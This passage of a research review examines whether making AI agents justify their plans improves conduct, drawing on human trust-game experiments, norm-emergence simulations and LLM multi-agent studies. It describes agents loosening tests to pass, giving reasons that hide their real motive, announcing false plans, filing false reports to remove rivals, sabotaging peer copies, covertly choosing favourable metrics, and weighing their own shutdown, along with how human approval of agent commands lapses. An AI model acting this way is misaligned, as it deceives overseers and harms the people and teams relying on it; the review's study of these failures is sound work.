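where *k* measures how much the sender minds departing from the audience's wishes. Xiao assumes that *k* rises as it becomes more likely that the sender will have to explain the decision.

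Suppose the computer chose $7 each and the sender thinks the outsider wants the truth. Honesty is worth 7 and lying is worth 10 − 3*k*, so the sender tells the truth if *k* is greater than 1. If the sender thinks the outsider approves of taking the $10, lying is worth 10 and honesty only 7 − 3*k*, so having to explain makes honesty less attractive.

The formula also allows for lies that the audience would approve of. Suppose the computer gave the sender $5 and the partner $9, and the sender thinks the outsider favours equal shares. The truth is worth 5 − 2*k* to the sender, a false report of $7 each is worth 7, and taking $10 is worth 10 − 3*k*. When *k* exceeds 1, the false report of $7 each is the best choice. Some participants in this situation reported equal shares and said they had lied because an even split was fair.

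After the games, Xiao asked senders to guess what the outsider thought they should have reported, and paid for correct guesses. In the simpler version, 38 per cent of senders who did not have to explain themselves had made the report they thought the outsider wanted, compared with 55 per cent of those who did have to. In the trust version, the figures were 37 and 56 per cent. When the computer had given the sender only $5, about a quarter of the senders who had to explain themselves thought the outsider wanted the truth, and having to explain themselves did not measurably reduce lying.

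This suggests that people followed the audience's expectations more than a general norm of honesty. The published article, *Justification and conformity* (Xiao, 2017), similarly concludes that pressure to justify discourages selfish behaviour more when more people believe the audience disapproves of it. However, the experiment cannot fully separate the audience's expectations from a general norm, because Xiao defines a norm as what a person believes others think they ought to do.

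The senders' reported beliefs are also hard to interpret because they were asked about them after they had chosen. In the trust version with equal shares, 88 per cent of the senders who had to explain themselves thought the outsider wanted the truth, against 65 per cent of the others. Preparing an explanation may have made them think harder about the outsider's view, as Xiao suggests. But senders who had told the truth may instead have found it natural to say that the truth was expected.

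The requirement probably worked partly because the outsider knew the computer's real choice, so a sender could not pass off a lie as the truth. The repair agent would find it easier to mislead a reviewer who had not read the specification. The instructions probably also helped by making senders begin their explanations with "I decide to tell the truth" or "I decide to lie". Senders in the other sessions did not have to label their reports this way, and the label itself may have put some people off lying.

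Even so, more than a third of the senders in the most favourable case lied and admitted it. Many of the liars wrote that they wanted more money and that the partner would never know. One gave "I like lying" as the first reason. Having to explain themselves did not stop people who were comfortable giving a selfish explanation, and the outsider could not reject it.

When norms conflict, a selfish choice may be easy to defend. Bicchieri and Mercier (2013), in *Self-serving biases and public justifications in trust games*, surveyed third parties and found support for the idea that people favour the norm that suits them when others would find that choice reasonable. The repair agent could do the same if the team also had a norm that tests must not raise false alarms.

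A chance to explain may even make people more selfish. Xiao cites a 2011 experiment by Andreoni and Rao in which people dividing money kept more when they could send the recipient a message. They gave more when the recipient could write to them. Xiao suggests the right thing to do is less clear in that game, where keeping the money requires no lie.

### Changing the wording without changing the conduct

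In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) tested whether language models write differently when told about an observer. They ran 100 debates on whether artificial intelligence is conscious, each with ten rounds and four agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The instructions were the same except for a notice about who, if anyone, was observing.

The main measure was the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The test is the test" has three different words out of five, a ratio of 0.6. The researchers calculated how much this ratio rose between the first and last rounds.

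| What the notice told the agents | Rise in the ratio | Average message length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| You are being monitored and evaluated, by unnamed observers | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI auditor is monitoring and evaluating you | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| University researchers are your audience but are not monitoring you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

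Vocabulary differed significantly only between messages monitored by university researchers and messages with the same researchers as a mere audience. The difference between monitored and unmonitored messages was not significant. The effect on length was statistically much clearer but small, with messages for an audience about 3 per cent longer than the rest. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo argue that models adapt more to human evaluators than to automated ones. The vocabulary results give this little support, because the AI auditor condition did not differ significantly from any other.

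Reading the messages showed that agents took much the same philosophical positions in every condition. Agents monitored by researchers tended to organise their arguments into numbered lists with headings, while agents told that nobody was watching wrote more flowing prose.

None of this measures conduct, because the agents had no rule to break and nothing to gain at anyone's expense. A repair agent could write a tidier report for an auditor and still loosen the test. The experiment by Bito et al. is better evidence because it measured votes, and models conformed more when their ballots were named.

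### When choices are public

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, measured choices that required the model to give something up. They told each model that it was one of many instances on a platform where instances earned credits by completing tasks. The platform deducted 10 credits per round for upkeep and shut down any instance whose balance fell below zero. The model then chose between two packages of work, each specifying what it and another model would do or earn.

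The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 with seven descriptions of another model, ranging from a continuation of the same instance to a stranger that spent its spare resources on video games. In the baseline condition, they told the tested model that the other model would receive neither the question nor the tested model's answer. In the public condition, they told it that all choices were visible and would be available to models it met in future.

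Models faced four kinds of choice. In the first, a model decided how many credits to give up so that the other model could earn 40. In the second, it chose between getting its own preferred kind of task and giving the other model more of its preferred tasks. In the third, it could accept its own shutdown so that the other model gained 10,000 credits. In the fourth, it could let the other model be shut down to gain 100 credits for itself.

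Making choices public made GPT-5.6 Sol more generous with credits and preferred tasks, but not more willing to accept its own shutdown or less willing to let its partner be shut down. GLM 5.3 also gave more credits and preferred tasks to models unlike itself when choices were public, while its survival choices stayed about the same. Claude Fable 5.1 barely changed, because it was already highly cooperative towards nearly every partner in the baseline and had little room to improve.

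A single word in the prompt sometimes affected GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior more than an audience did. The model often accepted shutdown for a "continuation" but almost never for a "fork", although the prompt described both as an instance with the same weights and context.

Perrault and Wilder interpret the response to publicity as concern for reputation, because future partners could return a favour or refuse one. Such concern differs from wanting a defensible reason. A model that cared only about its own credits might also be generous in public if it expected to earn more credits later as a result. The models were also told that their choices would be published, with no mention of their reasons, so they had no particular grounds to expect future partners to read their explanations.

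Another condition suggests that an observer's effect depends on what the observer rewards. The researchers told the models that they were in a simulated evaluation used for training, and that their reward was the number of credits they accumulated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became much less cooperative, and Claude Fable 5.1 began to value credits earned by copies of itself above those earned by other models. The models knew that someone was scoring them, but the score rewarded selfishness, so in Xiao's terms the audience wanted a different report. However, the condition introduced the evaluation and the reward together, so it cannot show which one changed the models' choices.

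### Reasons that left out the cause

Perrault and Wilder required a written reason in every condition, so their experiment cannot show whether the requirement affected cooperation. They had the model state its choice before its reason. Writing the reason therefore could not have influenced the choice, although private reasoning beforehand could have.

The study does show whether the stated reasons mentioned what had changed the behaviour. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol read each stated reason together with the model's private reasoning, or a summary of that reasoning where the developer released only that. GPT-5.6 Sol recorded whether the text gave reputation or reciprocity as a motive for cooperating and, in a separate comparison, whether it cited the partner's video gaming as a reason not to cooperate. The researchers checked 50 of these labels and agreed with 90 per cent of them.

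They then calculated how much of each change in behaviour came from responses that named the motive. Suppose publicity raises cooperation by 20 percentage points and responses that mention reputation account for 15 of them. Someone reading the responses would then see the motive for three-quarters of the change.

GLM 5.3's full private reasoning was available, and in most comparisons, responses that named the motive accounted for most of its change in behaviour. In one exception, involving preferred tasks, the model treated the video-game player noticeably differently from other partners, but its reasoning did not clearly attribute this to the gaming. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the text understated or barely mentioned several changes in behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1's text was more informative in most comparisons but did not reveal the cause in some.

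The two closed models may have named these motives in private reasoning that was not visible. But the labels also covered the reasons the models were required to state, which were available in full. If a motive was missing from those stated reasons, a reader who relied on them would have missed it too.

### When players can read each other's messages

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had two agents play a simple game about war. In each period, each agent either attacked or did nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best outcome for an agent was attacking while the other did nothing, the second best was peace, the third was mutual attack, and the worst was being attacked while doing nothing. The agents did not know how many periods the game would last. Four models, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, each played 20 games in each condition.

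In the baseline, 52 of the 80 games ended in war. When the agents could read each other's public messages from earlier periods, 34 did. The number of agents that attacked fell further, from 79 to 41, because in most of the wars that disappeared, both sides had attacked. The war rate fell by 45 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini and 40 for Gemini, but by only 5 for GPT-5. Sonnet never went to war in either condition.

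In the baseline, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, compared with 33 of the 34 with messages, before any agent could have read a message. The remaining war in each condition began in the second period. The whole net reduction therefore came from agents that had received no promise or argument from the other side. They behaved more peacefully when they knew that they could communicate and that the other agent would see what they wrote.

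This is the closest these experiments on language models come to isolating the effect of expecting a reader. Agents filled in a message field in every condition, and only one condition showed the messages to the other agent. But the messages could be promises, threats or proposals, and did not have to justify anything. Telling agents about a public channel may also have suggested that the game was about cooperation. And the baseline prompt asked for a message without explaining what would happen to it, so some baseline agents may have expected a reader too.

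Chupilkin also compared the reasons that agents recorded privately and found that the share of entries about trust and signalling rose from 5.1 to 14.0 per cent when messages were public. This increase does not explain the peaceful openings very well. A game that stayed peaceful for ten periods produced twenty entries, while an immediate war produced two, so most entries came from games that had already got past the first period. Many of the agents writing them had a record of friendly messages to discuss. The prompt also listed the action before the reasoning, so the entries may explain choices that the agents had already made.

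Some agents used the channel to propose rules. One GPT-5 agent suggested that neither side should attack without first announcing "ATTACK NEXT ROUND". Others openly justified aggression. Nearly half of GPT-5's public messages argued for attacking first or called attack the dominant strategy. Like the people who wrote that they had lied for money, these agents gave an honest reason for a selfish act and carried it out, and the other agent could not stop the attack by objecting.

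### Announced plans that agents did not follow

Public statements help others only if they reliably indicate what the agent will do. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, using a game with 20 agents running on GPT-5 Mini. The agents built up industry and armed forces, could attack their neighbours, and drew on a shared natural environment. If it ran out, everyone lost. In some runs, agents could tell their neighbours whom they planned to attack next, if anyone.

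The researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents did on the following turn. When agents had no explicit permission to lie, 44 per cent of announcements were false, compared with 65 per cent when they had permission. Most of the false announcements were bluffs, in which an agent threatened an attack and did not carry it out, or diversions, in which it named one target and attacked another. No more than about 2 per cent of announcements were promises of peace followed by an attack.

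These figures probably overstate deliberate deception. Bhandary and colleagues counted any mismatch between an agent's announcement and its action as a lie, but the agent could have changed its plan after seeing its neighbours' announcements or their latest resources. Changes of plan don't as easily explain why mismatches increased after agents received permission to lie.

Announcements were nevertheless associated with better results for the group as a whole. The environment ran out in 40 per cent of runs without them and 7 per cent of runs with them. The 7 per cent figure includes runs in which agents also received a record of their neighbours' past truthfulness; with announcements but no record, the figure was 13 per cent. Attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per run, and the average share of agents that survived fell from 65 to 35 per cent. Seeing the record barely changed the overall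 rate of false announcements, but it reduced broken promises of peace.

The agents did not have to justify their announced attacks, but a justification given in advance has the same weakness. The repair agent could get approval to fix the rounding and then loosen the test. Unless someone checks the finished change against the plan, a good explanation may only make the team less careful.

### The experiment that is missing

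None of these experiments with language models varies only whether agents must justify themselves to peers. Perrault and Wilder required a reason throughout, Chupilkin changed who could read a message, and Bhandary and colleagues' agents announced intentions without having to defend them. In the economic games described earlier, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues made every agent justify its decisions but showed the justifications to no other agent. Xiao's experiment makes the comparison, but with people.

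A version for the coding team could copy Xiao's design. In every run, the test agent would see the repair agent's plan and the resulting code change, but could not reject either. In half the runs, the repair agent would also have to explain its plan to the test agent before acting. In a further set of runs, it would write the same explanation after being told that the software would delete it unread. The experimenters would count loosened tests. If the deleted explanations reduced that count as much as the others did, the benefit would come from writing down reasons and not from having a reader.

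Researchers could also vary what the repair agent knows about its reader. In some teams, it would know that the test agent cares about the specification, and in others that the test agent cares only about passing tests. The written norm against editing tests would stay the same. If having to explain itself made the repair agent loosen more tests when its reader cared only about passing them, the requirement would be giving the reader's preferences more influence at the expense of the team's norm.

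## When peers accept or reject an explanation

An agent has more reason to care how it explains itself when its readers can penalise it. The most direct evidence comes from simulations of simple learning agents that follow if-then rules and do not use language models. Explanations made these agents look much more compliant to one another, but in the best-known case the agents abandoned a norm of keeping quiet at the same time. Experiments with language models have not repeated that comparison, but they show that language-model agents can be poor judges of one another, sometimes because they gain from a rejection and sometimes because they hardly ever refuse.

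### Phones that ring in meetings

The simulations go back to *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2018). Up to 1,000 agents moved between homes, parties, meetings, a library and an emergency room, and each decided whether to let its owner's phone ring. Each place and each type of caller had a norm about calls, and these norms could conflict.

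The agents revealed facts that the others could not see, such as who was calling and how urgently. Each observer worked out what it would have done in the same circumstances and based its sanction on that. Observers judged about 52 per cent of actions compliant when agents followed fixed norms, 61 to 64 per cent when agents learned from sanctions alone, and 82 to 83 per cent when they also revealed their circumstances. Revealing circumstances helped less among agents that cared mostly about their neighbours. These agents ignored calls they should have answered, and the figure rose only from 41.3 to 48.4 per cent.

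In *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms*, Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh (2022) kept the phones but had agents cite norms instead of listing facts. Each agent stores its norms as rules, such as "if the call is urgent, ring". A rule has a predicted reward, which is what the agent expects to get by following it, and a fitness, which rises when the rule's predictions are more accurate than those of other rules. A call then leads to the following steps:

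1. The agent of the person being called finds the rules that apply to the call.
2. It calculates a value for ringing and a value for silence, and usually picks the higher. Now and then it acts at random, to discover new rules.
3. It sends the rules that supported its choice to the agents of the people affected.
4. Each of those agents keeps the cited rules that it also follows, adds the rules it thinks the action broke, and recalculates which action is better.
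5. If the result matches what the first agent did, the observer withholds the sanction. If not, it imposes one, and the first agent revises what it expects from the rules it used.

Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, use the same learning method and write the value of an action *a* as

*V*(*a*) = Σ *F*ᵢ × *n*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ

The sum covers all applicable rules that recommend *a*. For each rule, *F* is its fitness, *n* is the number of copies the agent holds, and *p* is its predicted reward.

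Suppose Alice's sister calls urgently while Alice is in a meeting with Bob and Charlie. The numbers below are invented, and each agent holds one copy of each of its rules.

| Fitness × predicted reward | Alice's agent | Bob's agent | Charlie's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring if the call is urgent | 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.60 | 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.90 | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.50 |
| Ring if the caller is family | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | Not one of its rules | Not one of its rules |
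| Stay silent in a meeting | 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.70 | 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.80 | 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.80 |
| Value of ringing | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Value of silence | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Result | Rings | Accepts | Sanctions |

Without an explanation, Bob's agent would apply only its rule about meetings, but learning that the call was urgent changes its answer. The rule about family makes no difference to Bob's or Charlie's agent, because neither follows it. In this system, an explanation can succeed only if it appeals to norms the listener already holds.

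After a sanction, Alice's agent updates the predicted reward of both rules that recommended ringing:

*p* ← *p* + *β*(*r* − *p*)

Here *r* is the reward it received and *β*, the learning rate, is 0.1. If ringing brings a total reward of −0.5, the prediction for urgent calls falls from 1.0 to 0.85 and the one for family calls from 0.8 to 0.67. The value of ringing drops from 1.00 to about 0.85, still more than the 0.70 for silence. If nothing else changed, Alice's agent would need three such sanctions before it silenced the next call of this kind.

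Agents also create rules by combining and altering successful ones. An agent might broaden "ring if a friend calls urgently" to "ring if the call is urgent". Agrawal and colleagues say that a norm has emerged when more than 90 per cent of agents comply with it.

### What the explanations changed

The researchers compared three kinds of agent. The first followed fixed norms and chose at random when the norms conflicted. The second learned rules from rewards and sanctions. The third learned the same way but also gave and evaluated explanations. They ran each simulation eight times for 10,000 steps. They repeated the comparison in societies whose members cared about different people's payoffs, and measured how often the agents affected by an action perceived it as compliant.

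| Society | Whose payoffs count | Fixed norms | Learning | Learning and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Everyone's, equally | 27.06% | 55.65% | 88.81% |
| Selfish | The agent's own | 27.09% | 49.20% | 68.46% |
| Considerate | Other people's | 27.11% | 69.72% | 77.48% |
| Mixed | Half pragmatic agents, a quarter of each other kind | 26.99% | 57.55% | 77.69% |

Perceived compliance rose in every society, but the selfish society shows that it can be a poor measure of conduct. Two norms emerged there, to ring for urgent calls and to ignore casual calls from strangers, and equal shares of agents adopted them with and without explanations. Selfish agents gave no weight to their neighbours' reactions, so they learned nothing from rejected explanations. Their perceived compliance still rose by 19 percentage points, because their neighbours were selfish too and accepted any choice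 they would have made themselves.

In the pragmatic society, explanations did change how agents behaved. Agents that learned without them settled on fairly cautious norms, such as ringing for urgent calls, for people they knew, or in the emergency room. With explanations, the only general norm that emerged was "always ring", which 91.2 per cent of agents followed. It applied even in meetings and the library, where the agents with fixed norms had a rule to keep phones silent. The considerate agents also ended up ringing for both urgent and casual calls.

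The simulation's payoffs largely explain this. For example, someone sitting in the library next to one other person might get a casual call from a relative. Answering is worth 0.5 each to the caller and the person called, while ignoring the call is worth −0.5 to the caller and 0 to the person called. Without explanations, the neighbour loses 1 if the phone rings and gains 1 if it doesn't. The three people's payoffs then total 0 if it rings and 0.5 if it stays silent, so a pragmatic agent should keep the phone silent.

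If the neighbour accepts an explanation for the ringing, the neighbour gains 1 in the simulation instead of losing 1, even though the phone is just as loud. The total for ringing rises to 2, while silence is worth at most 0.5. People mind an interruption less when they know the reason for it, but few would enjoy a justified phone call in a library as much as quiet. Agrawal and colleagues checked their results against the payoffs from the 2018 study, but those reward accepted explanations in the same way.

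The figure of 88.81 per cent therefore describes a society in which nearly everyone accepts ringing because nearly everyone rings. A coding team could reach a similar score if all its agents loosened tests and accepted one another's reasons for doing so. To find out whether explanations help agents keep a norm, researchers would have to count violations of a standard that the agents cannot change.

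It is also unclear whether giving reasons achieved more than giving facts would have. An agent that cites its rule about urgent calls also tells its neighbours that the call was urgent. In a side comparison after 3,000 steps, perceived compliance was 73.77 per cent for agents that cited rules and 74.25 per cent for agents of the 2018 type, which disclosed all the circumstances. The rule-citing agents revealed about 20 per cent less information, which is an advantage where privacy matters. The two types also learn differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of giving reasons. But it suggests that the repair agent might persuade the test agent as well by pointing to the relevant line of the specification as by arguing its case.

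### Honest by design, and after the fact

None of these agents can lie, because the program forms each explanation by copying out the rules that produced the action. If an agent describes a call as urgent, the call is urgent. Ajmeri and colleagues left "white lies" to future research, giving the example of a man who says his son is in hospital when the son is in drug rehabilitation. A language model composes its explanation as new text, so it could describe any phone call as urgent. Unlike the simulated neighbours, its peers would need some way of checking whether the explanation was true.

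The explanations also accompany or follow the act. The phone has already rung by the time the neighbours evaluate the rules, so a sanction can only discourage the next call. The simulations therefore test whether agents learn from having to answer for what they did. Requiring agents to justify plans in advance would also let peers stop a bad plan. At least in people, the effect of having to explain a decision also depends on whether they learn of the requirement before or after they decide.

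### Choosing which reasons to give

Tzeng and colleagues asked what kind of explanation peers accept most readily. In their simulated pandemic, 200 agents decided whether to wear a mask when they met someone. Half valued health and half valued freedom. In one society, agents explained their choice by disclosing everything they knew about the situation. In another, they disclosed the rules behind the choice. In the third, which used a design called Exanna, they also disclosed rules but left out private facts that had no bearing on their own values or the listener's.

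In an example from the paper, Bella dislikes masks because they give her eczema. When a health-minded colleague notices that she isn't wearing one, Bella says that the surroundings are safe and doesn't mention her eczema. The colleague accepts this explanation.

Over ten runs of 30,000 steps, observers accepted 60 per cent of the filtered explanations and 58 per cent of each of the other kinds, a small gain. The Exanna agents withheld a quarter of their private information on average, while the others withheld almost none. This large gain in privacy is unsurprising, since the filter is designed to remove private facts. In five further runs, where every agent cared about both health and freedom to some degree, observers accepted 63.2 per cent of filtered explanations and 60.8 per cent of those with full disclosure, but the difference was not statistically significant.

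All three societies shared explanations, so the experiment compares types of explanation and cannot show whether explaining is better than saying nothing. Observers may have accepted filtered explanations at a higher rate because more of the agents were doing what the observers wanted, rather than because the explanations were more convincing. Exanna agents attracted more negative sanctions at first and then learned to give up their own goals more often, especially those that valued freedom.

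Some of that conduct looks more like deference than persuasion. In all three societies, agents learned to wear a mask around a health-minded colleague in the office even when they believed there was no risk of infection and preferred not to wear one.

The filter also makes explanations less complete. Everything Bella says is true, but a listener would not learn that eczema influenced her decision. Leaving out a medical condition is reasonable. But the same filter would let the repair agent mention false alarms, because the test agent cares about those, without disclosing that loosening the test was the quickest way to finish.

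A peer who objects can also explain why to the agent that broke the norm. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (2024), by the same three researchers, simulated healthy agents that could force infected ones into quarantine. Some also told the infected agents why they should stay at home, or hinted at their disapproval. Norms emerged faster in the society with hints. This simulation also assumed that all communication was "genuine and honest".

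### Peers that gain from a rejection

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studied language models that, unlike the phone agents, had something to gain by sanctioning a peer unfairly. These models marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots for users' votes, or fished a shared lake. They received written norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and could report one another for breaking them. In the simplest version, a single report removed the accused agent for the rest of the simulation.

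Half the agents in each run were well behaved. In some runs, the researchers had trained the other half on bad medical advice and insecure code, because earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. In other runs, they gave the other half prompts that ranged from a general instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to use reports as a weapon.

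The agents trained on bad advice and code broke more norms. In the marketing and chatbot environments, they also filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. Some wrote in their private reasoning about using reports to eliminate rivals. In those two environments, the simple rule removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as badly behaved ones.

In the fishing environment, the same agents mostly filed accurate reports. A marketing agent benefits from removing any rival, even one that follows the rules. In a shared lake, the agents that overfish do the most damage, so reporting them honestly is also the selfish choice. Agents with aggressive prompts reported others indiscriminately, which removed most of the fishing agents within three rounds.

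Ye and Steinhardt then looked for rules that were harder to abuse. They had a small language model check each report by reading the accused agent's recent actions and the accuser's stated justification. This usually helped, but an agent whose false report failed could file another. Removing agents whose reports failed the check discouraged abuse, but it punished honest mistakes as severely as deliberate false reports.

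A better approach was to estimate each agent's reliability over time. If checks have confirmed *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *f* of them, its reliability is

*ρ* = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

A new agent starts at 2/3, which is just enough for one report to trigger a check. Reports from less reliable agents count for less, so several of them must accumulate before anyone investigates. However, an agent can keep a respectable score by mixing false reports with true ones. To prevent this, the researchers made each false report cost more than the one before:

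*ρ* = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

An agent with ten confirmed and ten rejected reports has a reliability of 12/23, or 0.52, under the simple formula. Under the escalating formula with *k* set to 3, its reliability is 12/178, or 0.07, so its further reports pose little threat to the other agents.

Ye and Steinhardt compared five schemes in 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent, scoring each scheme on how well it removed agents that broke norms while sparing the rest. The scheme with escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Removing false accusers outright was best in five of the six combinations where prompts encouraged agents to abuse the reports, but in one other case it did worse than removing agents at random. Escalating penalties would be safer for someone who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect.

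These agents judged one another's conduct, and none of the schemes let an accused agent explain itself. A justification requirement would carry the same danger, though, because a peer that profits from a rejection has a reason to reject good plans. If the test agent and the repair agent competed for the same budget, the company could record how often later checks upheld the test agent's objections and how often the repair agent's claims about the specification turned out to be true.

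### Peers that rarely refuse

Peers with no reason to compete may be too accommodating. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, each agent had its own task, and one needed a change to a file that the other owned and could edit. When the review path was blocked, the agents did one another favours.

Across four models, owners did at least one such favour in 58.8 per cent of runs with small artificial repositories and 95 per cent of runs with tasks from real software projects. When the other agent asked directly, owners granted 51.0 per cent of requests in the artificial repositories and 83.3 per cent in the real ones. They explicitly refused in only 1.4 per cent of the artificial tasks and 3.9 per cent of the real ones. When they didn't make the change, they usually did nothing or endorsed the request without acting on it.

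In some tasks, the obvious change would break a service run by an absent team, even though a safe alternative was available. Favours harmed the absent team in 43.7 per cent of these cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused almost no harm, while Gemini 3.7 Flash harmed the team in up to 75 per cent of its favours on such tasks.

An agent could therefore give a true and sincere reason ("my task needs this setting and the reviewer is down") and still get a peer to make a harmful change. The peer hears from the agent making the request but not from the people the change would harm. The study did not vary whether agents gave reasons for their requests, so we can't tell from it whether an explanation made owners more willing to help.

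The researchers also tried different instructions with one of the models, GPT-6 Luna, which did favours in 86 per cent of tasks by default. When they told agents to send requests only to the reviewer, the agents stopped asking owners directly. But owners saw the messages to the reviewer in a shared channel and volunteered, so favours continued in 61 per cent of tasks. Removing the channel reduced this to 20 per cent. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required ended the favours, and the owners still finished their own work.

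This suggests that the billing team would do better with a rule about what the test agent may approve than with one about whom the repair agent may ask. Telling agents about the consequences of earlier changes may also help. When agents learned which earlier changes had broken the absent team's service, the share of favours on the risky tasks that were harmful fell from 43.9 to 20.7 per cent, while the number of favours rose slightly.

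### Knowing whom to believe

A peer that is neither hostile nor too obliging still has to work out whether an explanation is true. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this ability in several Claude models. A listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' areas overlapped, so its lies eventually contradicted the others' reports, but nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable.

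As the lies became more frequent, the routing decisions of Claude Mythos 5 remained about 85 per cent accurate, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Newer models generally did better, but the test made the liar easier to catch by providing three honest sources and repeated encounters. A test agent that reads one justification from one repair agent can compare it only with the specification.

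In another of Anthropic's tests, agents had to trust information that only one of them had. Groups of four chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts, though, was right almost every time.

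Making agents more suspicious would protect them from a lying scout, but it would also make them more likely to dismiss a colleague who alone has the decisive fact. Anthropic argues that people handle this problem with institutions such as reputation, courts and peer review, which reward honesty and correct misplaced trust, and that agents have no equivalent yet. The reliability scores that Ye and Steinhardt tested are an early attempt to build one.

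Adding peers may not help much if they all run on the same model, because copies of a model tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents began building a game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. If one copy concludes that a test is stricter than the specification, the others may well conclude the same, so unanimous agreement among five copies would be weaker evidence than it appears.

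Anthropic also observed agents that didn't know one another's reasons. It had three copies of a model rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work, for instance by locking accounts and running scripts that shut down competing programs. In most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or did not end, while 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

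Agents that made peace had often told one another their goals and realised that their instructions conflicted. Explaining themselves seems to have helped, though Anthropic did not run a version without communication between the agents.

In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter with a contest over whose version of the software performed best. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. It reminded itself in its private reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents accepted the contest, lost, and abandoned the jobs their users had given them.

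## People and automated reviewers as judges of plans

If a team can't rely on its agents to judge one another, a person or an automated reviewer can decide instead. But people often miss bad plans, particularly when an agent asks for approval many times or gives a plausible account of its work.

### Approving a plan or approving each action

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes several ways for software to involve a person. A plan preview shows the intended steps before the agent does anything consequential. A step confirmation pauses the agent before an action that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside its usual scope. An action explanation gives the system's reasons for considering a step appropriate. Only the action explanation has to include reasons. The repair agent from the billing example could present a plan ("change the rounding code, then run the tests") or ask permission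 to run a command without justifying either.

Users of Claude Code rejected 39 per cent of its plans but only 3 per cent of its permission prompts for single actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

This is weaker evidence for plan review than it looks. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that a careful reader would also approve. Users may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, and Anthropic doesn't report how many bad plans users accepted. Still, the figures suggest that people read plans and challenge them. Developers also see far fewer plans than prompts, which can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

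Approval prompts are often hard to judge, too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, users had let the software approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt displayed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

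Many people stop reading approval prompts or turn them off. By June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had switched to a mode without permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also mentions reviewing plans before execution as one form of oversight.

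Rejecting a plan can also rule out more than refusing a single command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that tools let users distinguish between denying one action and ruling out an entire approach. If a reviewer refuses only the repair agent's edit to the test, the agent can still make the program return 10.01 for that one invoice. Rejecting any plan that leaves the rounding unfixed rules out both changes.

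A plan can't cover everything that happens later. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A sensible person might well have approved the original plan to share the report. An automated check on the action itself stopped the leak.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. They worked in a prepared environment and approved or refused an agent's requests. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

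The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose from a mistake, so a developer responsible for a company's database might be more careful. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more attentive. Fatigue could explain the decline over a session, but the testers who got through more than 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

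Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those using the classifier. This comparison is less controlled because users chose their own mode.

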